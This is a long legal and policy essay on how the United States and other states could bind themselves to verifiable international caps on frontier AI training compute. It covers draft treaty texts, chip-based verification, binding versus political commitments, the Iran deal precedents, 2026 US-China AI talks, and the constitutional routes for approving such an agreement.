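# Who may bind a state to verifiable limits on frontier AI training: executive or legislative authority

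## What a training limit asks of a state, and what makes it binding

An international limit on AI training is a promise between states that nobody within their borders will use more than an agreed amount of computation to train a single AI model. No governments have made such a promise yet. The case for one comes mainly from researchers who fear that AI systems far stronger than today's could escape human control or set off wars, and who doubt that any company or country will hold back while its rivals continue.

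For a state to commit to a training limit, someone needs the power to make the promise on its behalf, and someone needs the power to make companies keep it, since companies do most of the training. In most countries, these powers are divided between the executive (a president or cabinet, and the ministries) and the legislature. How they are divided depends a good deal on what the promise contains.

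### What a cap counts

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It begins with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computers feed in data, measure the error in the network's output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. For the largest models, they repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a training cap is an upper limit on the total FLOP of one run. The cap does not limit the speed of computation, and even a small group of chips can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

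Limiting the arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOP, is an indirect way to control what AI can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal so far for such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They would prefer to limit the finished system's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before a training run, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance.

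Training computation also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held for five years, a training run at the end of the period could achieve as much as a run about 240 times (3⁵) larger at the start. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models each year, so any agreement meant to last needs somebody with the authority to lower the cap.

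### What checking a cap requires

A foreign government can use satellites to detect a large data centre by its footprint, power lines and waste heat, but not to determine what the chips are doing. The chips that train new models can also run finished ones for customers, a use called inference that most proposals would not restrict.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide verification into three steps. Verifiers locate the chips, rule out the facilities that could not support a large training run, and confirm that the remaining ones are not carrying one out. One way to confirm this is a method they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors test the register, perhaps by rerunning a sample of the jobs. The operator also shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained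 to hide a forbidden run.

They advise governments to track AI chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Only a handful of firms make the chips, so governments can monitor the supply chain. Searching for buildings is less reliable because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, and several medium-sized data centres may one day be able to replace a giant one.

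Most of the technical methods in the survey still need years of research. Until they are ready, inspectors can visit data centres and count chips instead. This reliance on access matters more to the legal question than the engineering does, because each step of the check requires a private owner to declare what it has and where, admit inspectors, or hand over records. A government that promises verification is therefore promising that private owners will cooperate, and it needs the means to compel them.

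### The most detailed draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, with commentary. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer may train only after its government has reported the run, with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have approved it in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. The limits are low enough that the ban would cover runs of a size companies had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because developers have published many of them and nobody can recall the copies.

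The hardware rules are stricter still. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, may operate only in a declared and monitored facility. Each party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find such clusters, list them and move them into declared sites. If the agreement's governing council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host state must open it within 24 hours. The draft also restricts some AI research.

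That council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. Declared sites are monitored continuously, but inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of both members, so either country could block a search of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this with a council of fifteen that approves inspections by majority. It seems unlikely that the United States or China would accept that.

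The draft has almost no provisions on how a state joins. Its deadlines run from "entry into force", but no article specifies when that happens or provides for signature or ratification. The book's version has the same omission, and in the book the drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law.

Article IV of the draft bars a party from conducting a forbidden training run or permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct one. Article IX commits each party to create or empower an agency, and to pass or amend statutes so that the agency can punish forbidden research. The draft has no matching clause on statutes for the training cap itself. The commentary does cite American precedents, such as the 1998 act by which Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the drafters evidently expect legislatures to act. They do not say whether this should happen before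 or after a state joins. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it "decides" that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but the draft does not specify which of the state's organs makes that decision.

Some of this silence is normal, because treaties usually let each state settle who approves them at home. But they do usually specify whether a signature is enough or ratification must follow, and that choice determines how much time a legislature has to be heard.

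### The example agreement

It helps to have something smaller and more definite to work with. The following agreement is invented. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are round ones chosen for illustration. The United States and China conclude it, other states may join, and for five years each party promises that:

- (a) nobody in its jurisdiction will carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP;
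- (b) it will declare every site that holds 10,000 or more advanced chips, meaning chips of the H100 class or better;
- (c) it will admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice.

A joint technical body may lower the cap during the five years. The text does not yet specify whether the promises are legally binding or who must approve them.

Its cap is a hundred times higher than the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and its threshold for declaring chips is more than six hundred times higher. The two numbers belong together, as some arithmetic shows. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs waste much of that, so take 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent. Then:

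10,000 chips × 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per second = 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

An undeclared site just under the threshold would thus need most of a year to reach the cap, and inspectors or informants might well notice it in that time. But Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent use and a coarser 8-bit format, in which chips work faster, and on those figures the same 10,000 chips need only about 117 days. Even at the slower rate, two linked sites of 9,000 chips each, neither of which has to be declared, would reach the cap in about 160 days. The stricter draft leaves far less room for cheating, because 16 H100s would take roughly 500 years at the slower rate.

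In return, the looser threshold places a lighter burden on the law, partly because it covers far fewer owners. It also falls at about the size of site that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find without help. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether the services could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

The larger a site is, the greater the share of its computing its operator would have to account for to prove that it hosted no forbidden run. At 4×10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips uses 876 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator would have to account for about 92 per cent of them. At a site with 10,000 chips, the share would be only about a fifth. The heaviest demands for disclosure would therefore fall on the largest developers, whose records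 are also the ones that rivals and foreign governments would most like to see.

### Bound abroad and bound at home

Suppose the example agreement is in force as a binding treaty, and a company in Texas begins a training run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP. Two separate things may then be true.

If the United States owes China a legal duty to prevent the run, the run puts the United States in breach. China may then complain, demand that the run stop, or in a serious case suspend its own performance of the agreement. This is the agreement's international effect, and it concerns only states. The company is not a party, so it has broken no promise to China.

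The company may also owe a duty under American law not to start the run. That is domestic effect, and in most cases it takes a statute, with an agency to apply it and a penalty for those who disobey. (Courts can apply some treaties directly. Lawyers call these self-executing, and a cap that depends on licences, records and inspections is a poor candidate.)

An international commitment and a domestic law that binds developers can each exist without the other. If the President has validly committed the country but Congress has passed nothing, officials may have no power to stop the Texas run, and the United States is still in breach. So when two presidents announce a training limit at a summit, developers may not yet be bound by it. A strict licensing law is also no evidence that a country has made a commitment to another. If Congress has passed a cap without an agreement, the company must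 obey it, but China has no legal claim, and Congress can repeal the cap the next year without breaching an obligation to another country.

### How a state gives its consent

The rules for making binding promises between states are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. China is a party, but the United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it. Between these two, the rules therefore apply only as far as they are customary law, which is practice that states follow because they think the law requires it. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in the International Trade Centre's guide to treaties, describes the Convention as a codification of binding custom. That may not be true of every article, but the US State Department accepts many of the provisions as custom.

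Under the Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. Even if the two governments call the example agreement an "accord" or a "framework", its status as a treaty depends on whether they intend to create legal obligations.

States must also act through people with the authority to bind them. Article 7 of the Convention lets a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister perform every act needed to conclude a treaty, with no proof of authority beyond the office. Anyone else, such as a commerce secretary or the head of an AI safety institute, normally needs a document called full powers. If a person without authority signs, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it (Article 8). Legislators are not among the officials Article 7 exempts from showing proof, so foreign governments deal with a state's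 executive and may ordinarily assume it has the authority it claims.

Signature comes next. It binds the state by itself if the text so provides or the negotiators so intend (Article 12). Otherwise it settles the wording and signals an intention to go on, and the state consents later by ratification (Article 14). Ratification is an act of the executive towards the other states, usually the exchange or deposit of a formal document. Strictly, the legislature only approves the treaty, though people often say that a senate or parliament "ratifies" it. An executive that has won approval may still decide not to ratify. In the example agreement, negotiators influence the timetable mainly by choosing between signature alone and ratification. Signature alone could bind both countries to the cap on the day of a summit, while ratification would give legislatures time to consider approval and pass the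 statutes needed to carry out the promises.

The treaty then enters into force on the date it sets or in the way it describes. If it has no such clause, Article 24 of the Convention brings it into force once every negotiating state has consented. The draft by Scher and colleagues lacks this clause, so the default would apply. That would work with two negotiating states, but with thirty, one slow parliament could keep the 120-day deadline for registering chips from starting.

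Between signature and entry into force, Article 18 obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. This is much weaker than a duty to obey the treaty early. A single run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the interval would probably not violate it, since the cap could still limit later runs. A government programme to scatter chips among hidden sites of 9,000 each, so that promise (b) no longer covered any of them, seems much more likely to violate it. The executive can create this interim duty alone, by signing, and can also end it alone. The Bush administration ended one in 2002, when it notified the United Nations that the United States would not join the treaty on the International Criminal Court, which the Clinton administration had signed.

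Once the treaty is in force, the state must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not cite its internal law to justify a failure to perform. The United States, for example, could not defend a breach against China by saying that Congress would not pass the statute or that US courts would not let inspectors in.

Article 46 lets a state disown its consent in one narrow case, when the person who gave it violated a domestic rule on the power to conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance and the violation manifest, which means objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and according to normal practice. States seldom meet this test. Nigeria tried in a boundary case against Cameroon, arguing that its head of state had signed a declaration in 1975 without the approval that its constitution required. In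 2002 the International Court of Justice agreed that such rules are fundamental but held that the violation was not manifest, because a limit on a head of state's power must at least be properly publicised, and because states have no general duty to keep up with one another's constitutional arrangements.

If a President brought the example agreement into force on his own authority, and a later government argued that he had needed the Senate's consent, the United States would probably lose. Its Constitution is well known, but American practice recognises more than one route to a binding agreement, and American lawyers disagree about which subjects need which route. A Chinese official could honestly reply that nothing about the President's signature looked irregular.

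Negotiators can easily reduce this risk. Under a clause found in many agreements, the agreement enters into force only when each side has notified the other in writing that it has completed its internal procedures. In the example agreement, this clause would give both legislatures time to act before the cap took effect, and it would give China a formal American statement to rely on. Each government would still have to determine which procedures its own law requires.

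## Choosing between a binding agreement and a political commitment

The negotiators of the example agreement must first decide whether it will be legally binding, because the approvals it needs depend on that choice. Instead of a binding agreement, governments often choose a political commitment, a promise that the parties don't intend to be binding under international law. They may publish it and carry it out for years. If one government stops, the others can protest or retaliate, but they have no legal claim.

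The main attraction of a non-binding political commitment is speed. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the United States told a UN body of legal experts in 2025 that non-binding texts are flexible and come with "minimal procedural or other requirements". The President can make one without a vote in Congress. For every non-binding text that the State Department reported to Congress up to October 2025, it cited only the President's constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy.

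### How to tell which form a text takes

Since a text's title does not decide its status, lawyers look for the governments' intention in the wording, and the verbs are usually the quickest guide. Here is the first promise of the example agreement in a binding version:

> Each Party shall ensure that nobody in its jurisdiction carries out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. This Agreement shall enter into force when each Party has notified the other in writing that it has completed its internal procedures.

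And here it is as a political commitment:

> The participants intend to prevent training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in their jurisdictions. They will apply this arrangement from the day of signature. It creates no rights or obligations under international law.

Treaties ordinarily use "shall" and "Party" and include a clause on entry into force. "Participants" and "intend" suggest a political commitment, and the disclaimer removes most of the remaining doubt. "Will" is harder to interpret, because British officials use it in memoranda they do not mean to be binding, but a company's lawyer would read it as a firm promise.

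A government that later registers a text with the UN Secretariat evidently considers it binding, because Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties. Failure to register is much weaker evidence that a text is not binding, because an unregistered treaty is still valid, although a state may not rely on it before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice.

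Negotiators can also bind their countries without meaning to. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later insisted that he had never intended to conclude an agreement, but in 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes were one because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. In 1933 the Court's predecessor had even held Norway to a spoken assurance from its foreign minister that it would make no difficulty over Denmark's claim to Greenland. A government that wants only a political commitment on AI should therefore say so in writing.

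### The Iran deal of 2015

Verification does not require a binding agreement. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union, was a political commitment that included some of the most intrusive inspections any country has accepted.

The Iran nuclear deal set numerical limits, like a training cap. Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the enrichment sites and followed the supply chain from uranium mills to centrifuge workshops, much as AI researchers now propose to follow chips. If Iran refused them entry to a suspected site, the deal had a procedure for settling the dispute within 24 days. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions.

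Nobody signed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Its text described the steps to be taken as "voluntary measures" and used "will" rather than "shall". In autumn 2015, the State Department told a member of Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

The Obama administration made the Iran nuclear deal a political commitment mainly because it lacked the votes for a treaty, which would have needed the support of 67 senators if all were present. In March 2015, 47 senators signed an open letter warning Iran's leaders that a later president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty, he replied that getting one through the Senate had become physically impossible.

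Two features made a political commitment workable for the Iran deal, and the example agreement has neither. First, President Obama could carry out the American side on his own, because the United States owed Iran little besides sanctions relief and Congress had written waivers into the sanctions statutes. No American company had to admit an inspector. Second, Iran already owed the International Atomic Energy Agency considerable access under a binding safeguards agreement required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal added limits and further access. AI has no comparable treaty or inspectorate to build on.

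The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May 2015 before the negotiations had finished, covered any nuclear agreement with Iran "regardless of the form it takes". The administration therefore could not avoid review by calling the deal a political commitment. The President had to send Congress the text and annexes within five days of reaching an agreement. For the next 30 days, or 60 if the text arrived between 10 July and 7 September, he could not lift statutory sanctions. During that period Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, which would have kept those sanctions in place.

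But the President could veto the resolution, and its supporters would then have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. The resolution never reached him, because only 58 senators voted to end debate on it, two short of the number required. Under the Act, the support of 34 senators was enough to save the deal, the same number that can defeat a treaty if every senator votes.

Leaving the deal was even easier. The Act required the President to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying, among other things. In October 2017 President Trump declined to certify, which gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions by a fast procedure, but Congress did not act. In May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The sanctions statutes were still in place, so he only had to stop waiving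 them. He did not have to give notice, and he did not first take a complaint through the deal's dispute procedure. The deal had taken 20 months of intensive negotiation and lasted about two and a half years, according to *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power. Iran stayed within the limits for roughly a year after the US withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages. President Biden tried to revive the deal and failed.

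Iran had no legal claim under the 2015 nuclear deal, so it sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop obstructing trade in certain humanitarian goods. A state can therefore withdraw from a political commitment without breaching it, but its later actions can still breach a separate binding agreement.

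It is unclear how much the form contributed to the collapse, because presidents leave binding agreements as well. Executive Functions cites the Paris climate agreement, which the United States has joined twice and left twice. Those exits took longer. Trump announced the first in 2017 and it took effect in November 2020, and the second took about a year. The binding form did not prevent either exit, but it gave the other parties time to prepare.

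### The Iran memorandum of June 2026

In June 2026, after a war that began on 28 February, Trump announced a new deal with Iran, apparently a memorandum of understanding a page and a half long. Vice President Vance called it a "very general document", and the administration had not published the text when Executive Functions discussed it. In *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, a July commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Molly Nixon (2026) listed the memorandum as "at least arguably" among recent non-binding arrangements.

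Neither commentator gives a final text or reports that the President sent one to Congress. If the memorandum deals with Iran's nuclear programme, the Review Act should apply whether or not the memorandum is binding. According to Executive Functions, a review would probably have little effect, because it would delay sanctions relief by at most 60 days and only supermajorities in both houses could stop the deal. Without an agreed public text, nobody outside the two governments can apply the tests of wording, entry into force and registration, so the memorandum is a poor precedent for either a binding agreement or a political commitment.

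### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up at the last two meetings. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but not to limit training.

At the Washington summit in late September, the two countries set up what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and was to meet next by November, and the countries also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel.

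Its content is less clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the governments had agreed only "in principle to explore" a mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, which falls short of agreeing to establish one.

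Legally, this is a political commitment at most. A fact sheet is one government's summary of a meeting, and the quoted passages contain no duty definite enough for either side to breach, except perhaps to hold the next exchange on time. They do not restrict training runs. The channel would not verify anything either, because each government would decide what to report. It might still help a later agreement by getting officials on both sides used to discussing accidents at AI laboratories, which such an agreement would require.

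The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account to CNBC the next day. He described the understanding in two ways, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The broader version is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The narrower version is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would cover a system that picks targets for a single drone, but the narrower one probably would not.

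The Chinese account mentions no military pledge. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, drew on a report by the official news agency Xinhua that Xi urged both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This covers more than Bessent's version but is vaguer, and Xinhua presented it as Xi's own appeal rather than something the two men had agreed.

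| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | Bessent, in a television interview | Xinhua, in its report of the meeting |
| Subject | Military decisions that use AI | AI safety risks in general |
| Substance | A human takes part, at least in major operations | Closer coordination, and AI under human control |
| Presented as | Something both presidents agreed | Something Xi called for |

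VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. The same day, 19 November, China, Russia and the United States released a joint declaration in Shenzhen, reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreeing to hold talks on nuclear risk, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The AI understanding was evidently less settled, or one side did not want it in writing.

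A spoken promise can bind a state, as Norway's did, but a court would first have to find that the United States and China meant the same thing and intended it to be legally binding. One minister's television interview is weak evidence of either. The understanding on military AI also does not address how much computation a company may use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice.

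For now, the restraints on computing power between the United States and China come from the United States alone. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. The export rules may well reduce what Chinese developers can train, but they do not limit American developers.

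Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects that meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce. The day after Shenzhen, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. If he holds to that position, it would seem to rule out a cap with foreign inspectors.

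### A promise by companies

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. No foreign government took part, so the Accord is not an international commitment of any kind, although people sometimes add it to this list. China would have no grounds to complain if every signatory ignored it.

The Accord does not bind the companies either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by someone who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the Accord is none of these. In its main clause, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A government lawyer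 would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

An accord of this sort could still support a training limit. A president who had made a political commitment to China might ask the same six companies to observe the cap voluntarily while Congress considered a statute. But the Accord would give him no power to compel them, and he would have no promise from any developer that had not signed it.

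### What Congress gets to see

A president can make a political commitment without congressional approval but may have to report it to Congress under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972. Congress passed the Act because presidents were making binding agreements without the Senate, and sometimes without telling any legislators. The Act covered only binding agreements until 2022, when Congress extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments." Each month, the Secretary of State must now send the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every agreement and qualifying instrument from the previous month, with an explanation of the legal authority for each.

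A non-binding text can qualify in two ways, one of which is that it could reasonably have a significant impact on American foreign policy. According to CRS, the State Department judges this by factors such as whether the text affects the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States, requires changes to American law, or creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation. A political commitment to the example agreement's cap would meet all three.

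The other way is a written request from the chair or the ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of either committee. The President's opponents can therefore demand a text even when they control neither house. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate committee requested the text of an arrangement under which El Salvador held people the United States had removed. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report the next month. A chair or ranking member could use the same procedure to find out what the two governments had written down about the AI incident channel.

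The Act has a large exemption for non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or any part of the intelligence community. Law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act, and Nixon reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response.

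An AI arrangement could easily fall within the exemption. The Pentagon might make an arrangement on human control of weapons, or an intelligence agency might agree with its Chinese counterpart on how to exchange data about undeclared chip sites, which is central to verification. Because the exemption is part of the definition of a qualifying instrument, a committee's letter would probably not make such a text qualify.

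The Act may also not cover nonbinding oral commitments. It requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements, but CRS finds no such express rule for nonbinding ones and warns that courts might infer that Congress did not mean to impose one. The Shenzhen understanding could fall outside the Act both because it is unwritten and because it concerns a military subject.

Compliance is patchy even where the Act plainly applies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, examined 311 unclassified agreements and non-binding instruments that the State Department had reported between October 2023 and March 2025. According to Nixon's summary of the results, nearly a third reached Congress late, including one agreement from early November 2024 that arrived only at the end of March. The department also missed its 120-day deadline for publishing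 texts about half the time. It had to explain its legal authority for the non-binding instruments, and did so with one stock sentence about the President's power to represent the nation. Duncan Hollis, a law professor whom Nixon quotes, believes compliance has worsened since.

Late reporting has few consequences, and Congress gets no vote on what is reported. Nixon favours rules that would keep an instrument from taking effect until Congress has had it for a set time, and would automatically cut off money for any agreement that the executive reports late. The Iran Review Act shows that Congress can impose a waiting period on one subject, whatever form the commitment takes. Congress could pass a similar act for AI training, but an exact copy would again let a president proceed with the support of only 34 senators.

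### The choice for the example agreement

As a political commitment, the example agreement could take effect on the day of a summit. The joint technical body could lower the cap as training methods improved, and neither government would have to consider whether the change needed new domestic approval. If the inspections went badly, both governments could stop without a legal dispute.

The main danger of a political commitment is also that a government can easily drop it. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A government that dropped the commitment without notice could let a company finish a forbidden run within a month, perhaps before a rival state had assembled the chips and data for its own. The commitment could include a promise to give twelve months' notice, but that promise would not be legally binding either.

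The Texas company would have the same duties under American law either way, but the choice would matter to China. Under a political commitment, China could respond to the company's training run only by objecting or by abandoning its own promises.

Speed is a weaker argument for a political commitment here than it was in 2015. Obama could deliver the sanctions relief he had promised Iran by signing waivers. A president who promised inspections of private data centres would probably need Congress to compel their owners. If Congress has to pass a statute anyway, avoiding a vote on the agreement saves less time. China would also have good reason to distrust a political commitment, because Iran accepted inspections under one and still lost its sanctions relief.

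An agreement can combine binding and nonbinding terms. The Paris Agreement requires countries to report but does not bind them to meet their emissions targets. Negotiators could likewise use "shall" for declarations and inspections and "intend" for the cap. This would make the intrusive measures legally binding and leave the cap easy to change. But both countries could then legally exceed the cap, even if inspectors detected it, which would defeat much of the agreement's purpose.

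The better choice for a five-year limit is probably the binding version of all three promises, including the clause that delays entry into force until both countries complete their internal procedures. The drawback is that developers could train whatever they liked in the meantime. The two presidents could reduce that risk by issuing a short political commitment at the signing, stating that they intend to observe the cap until the agreement enters into force.

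## Choosing the American route: Senate, Congress or President alone

The President can make the example agreement binding on the United States in three ways. If two-thirds of the senators present consent, it is an Article II treaty, named after the part of the Constitution that gives him and the Senate this power. If he acts under a statute that both houses have passed, it is a congressional-executive agreement. If he relies on his constitutional powers alone, it is a sole executive agreement. International law treats all three alike, so the United States would be equally bound to China whichever he used, but they differ in who in Washington can stop him.

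The Constitution sets out a procedure only for treaties, but presidents now seldom use it. By the State Department's count, the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, so about 6 per cent were treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) cites a 2020 study that found that "well over ninety percent" of American international agreements since the late 1930s have been executive agreements.

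Many executive agreements deal with routine business. *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the State Department's manual for its officials, gives examples such as weather stations and educational exchanges. Presidents also do not usually act alone. The Congressional Research Service found that, in the reports to Congress published up to October 2025, the department relied on statutes more than on any other authority for its executive agreements. The total number of agreements is therefore weak evidence of whether a president could bind the country to a training cap by himself.

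### Two-thirds of the Senate

After signing a treaty, the President sends the text to the Senate, usually with an article-by-article analysis from the State Department. It goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can hold hearings and draft a resolution of advice and consent but does not have to act. President Clinton submitted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and the full Senate has never voted on it. A pending treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next, unlike a bill, which expires when a Congress ends.

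The committee can write conditions into the resolution. A reservation changes what the United States promises, while an understanding states how it interprets a term. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. For the example agreement, senators might insist that inspectors never copy a company's model, or that the joint technical body get the Senate's approval before lowering the cap. Because the agreement has only two parties, a reservation amounts to a counteroffer and would take effect only if China accepted it.

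The full Senate then votes on the resolution. If it passes, the treaty goes back to the President, who decides whether to ratify.

The statute that gives officials power over companies must also pass the House, and it may come after the treaty takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for the United States in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. For about eighteen months, the country was obliged under the treaty to allow inspections of its chemical industry but had no statute to carry them out.

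Congress took the steps in the opposite order for the Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. In December 2020 Congress passed a statute limiting their production, and in September 2022 the Senate consented to the amendment by 69 votes to 27. Kigali is a useful model for a training cap because it also limits what private companies may produce, and because 21 Republicans voted for it under a Democratic president.

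### A majority of both houses

Congress can authorise an agreement before the President negotiates it (*ex ante*) or approve one he has already negotiated (*ex post*). Brookings (2020) describes the *ex ante* kind as the more common. Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*, an annotated guide to the Constitution, traces *ex ante* authorisation to an early statute that let the Postmaster General make arrangements with foreign postmasters.

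Authorising statutes vary in how much discretion they give the President. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) contrasts the Foreign Assistance Act with the CLOUD Act. The first lets the President supply military aid on whatever terms he thinks will promote peace. The second allows agreements on sharing data with foreign police only if the other country robustly protects privacy and civil liberties and the agreement meets a detailed list of requirements.

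A statute for the example agreement would probably resemble the CLOUD Act. Congress could authorise a cap within a stated range, specify what inspectors may see, and require the President to certify regularly that China was complying. It could also make the authority expire after five years.

Congress can combine the two methods by authorising negotiations in advance while reserving a vote on the result. A "report-and-wait" law is a weaker version. Like the Iran Review Act, it gives Congress a set time to pass a resolution of disapproval, which the President can veto. Congress uses this for nuclear cooperation agreements, among others.

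Congress cannot easily force a reluctant president to negotiate. When a statute required the Secretary of State to negotiate a convention protecting sea turtles, a federal appeals court held that the requirement violated the separation of powers. Congress has since passed similar instructions, and presidents have sometimes announced that they would treat them as advice. If Congress wanted a training limit, it could offer the President authority and money, and could cap American training by statute, but it could not make him sign an agreement with China.

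### The President alone, or under an earlier treaty

The State Department's manual lists four constitutional sources for a sole executive agreement: the President's authority to represent the nation abroad, to receive ambassadors and recognise governments, to command the armed forces, and to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed". An agreement on this basis must not conflict with a statute that Congress had the power to pass.

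An earlier treaty is a fourth source of authority. When the Senate has consented to a treaty that provides for further agreements, the President may conclude them without returning to Congress. The Supreme Court accepted this in the 1950s in a case about American soldiers in Japan. The Senate had approved a security treaty that allowed for a later agreement on which country would try soldiers accused of crimes, and knew at the time that such an agreement was planned. CRS considers it unclear whether the Court would have reached the same result if the Senate had not known.

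By that standard, no existing treaty looks like a good basis for the example agreement. The UN Charter commits members to cooperate for peace, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. Neither mentions computation, and the senators who approved them in 1945 and 1969 cannot have had a training cap in mind. Once an AI treaty existed, however, presidents might rely on it to make further agreements settling the technical details of inspecting chips. The State Department has similarly cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, together with its implementing statute, as authority for agreements on testing the skill of laboratories that analyse chemical samples.

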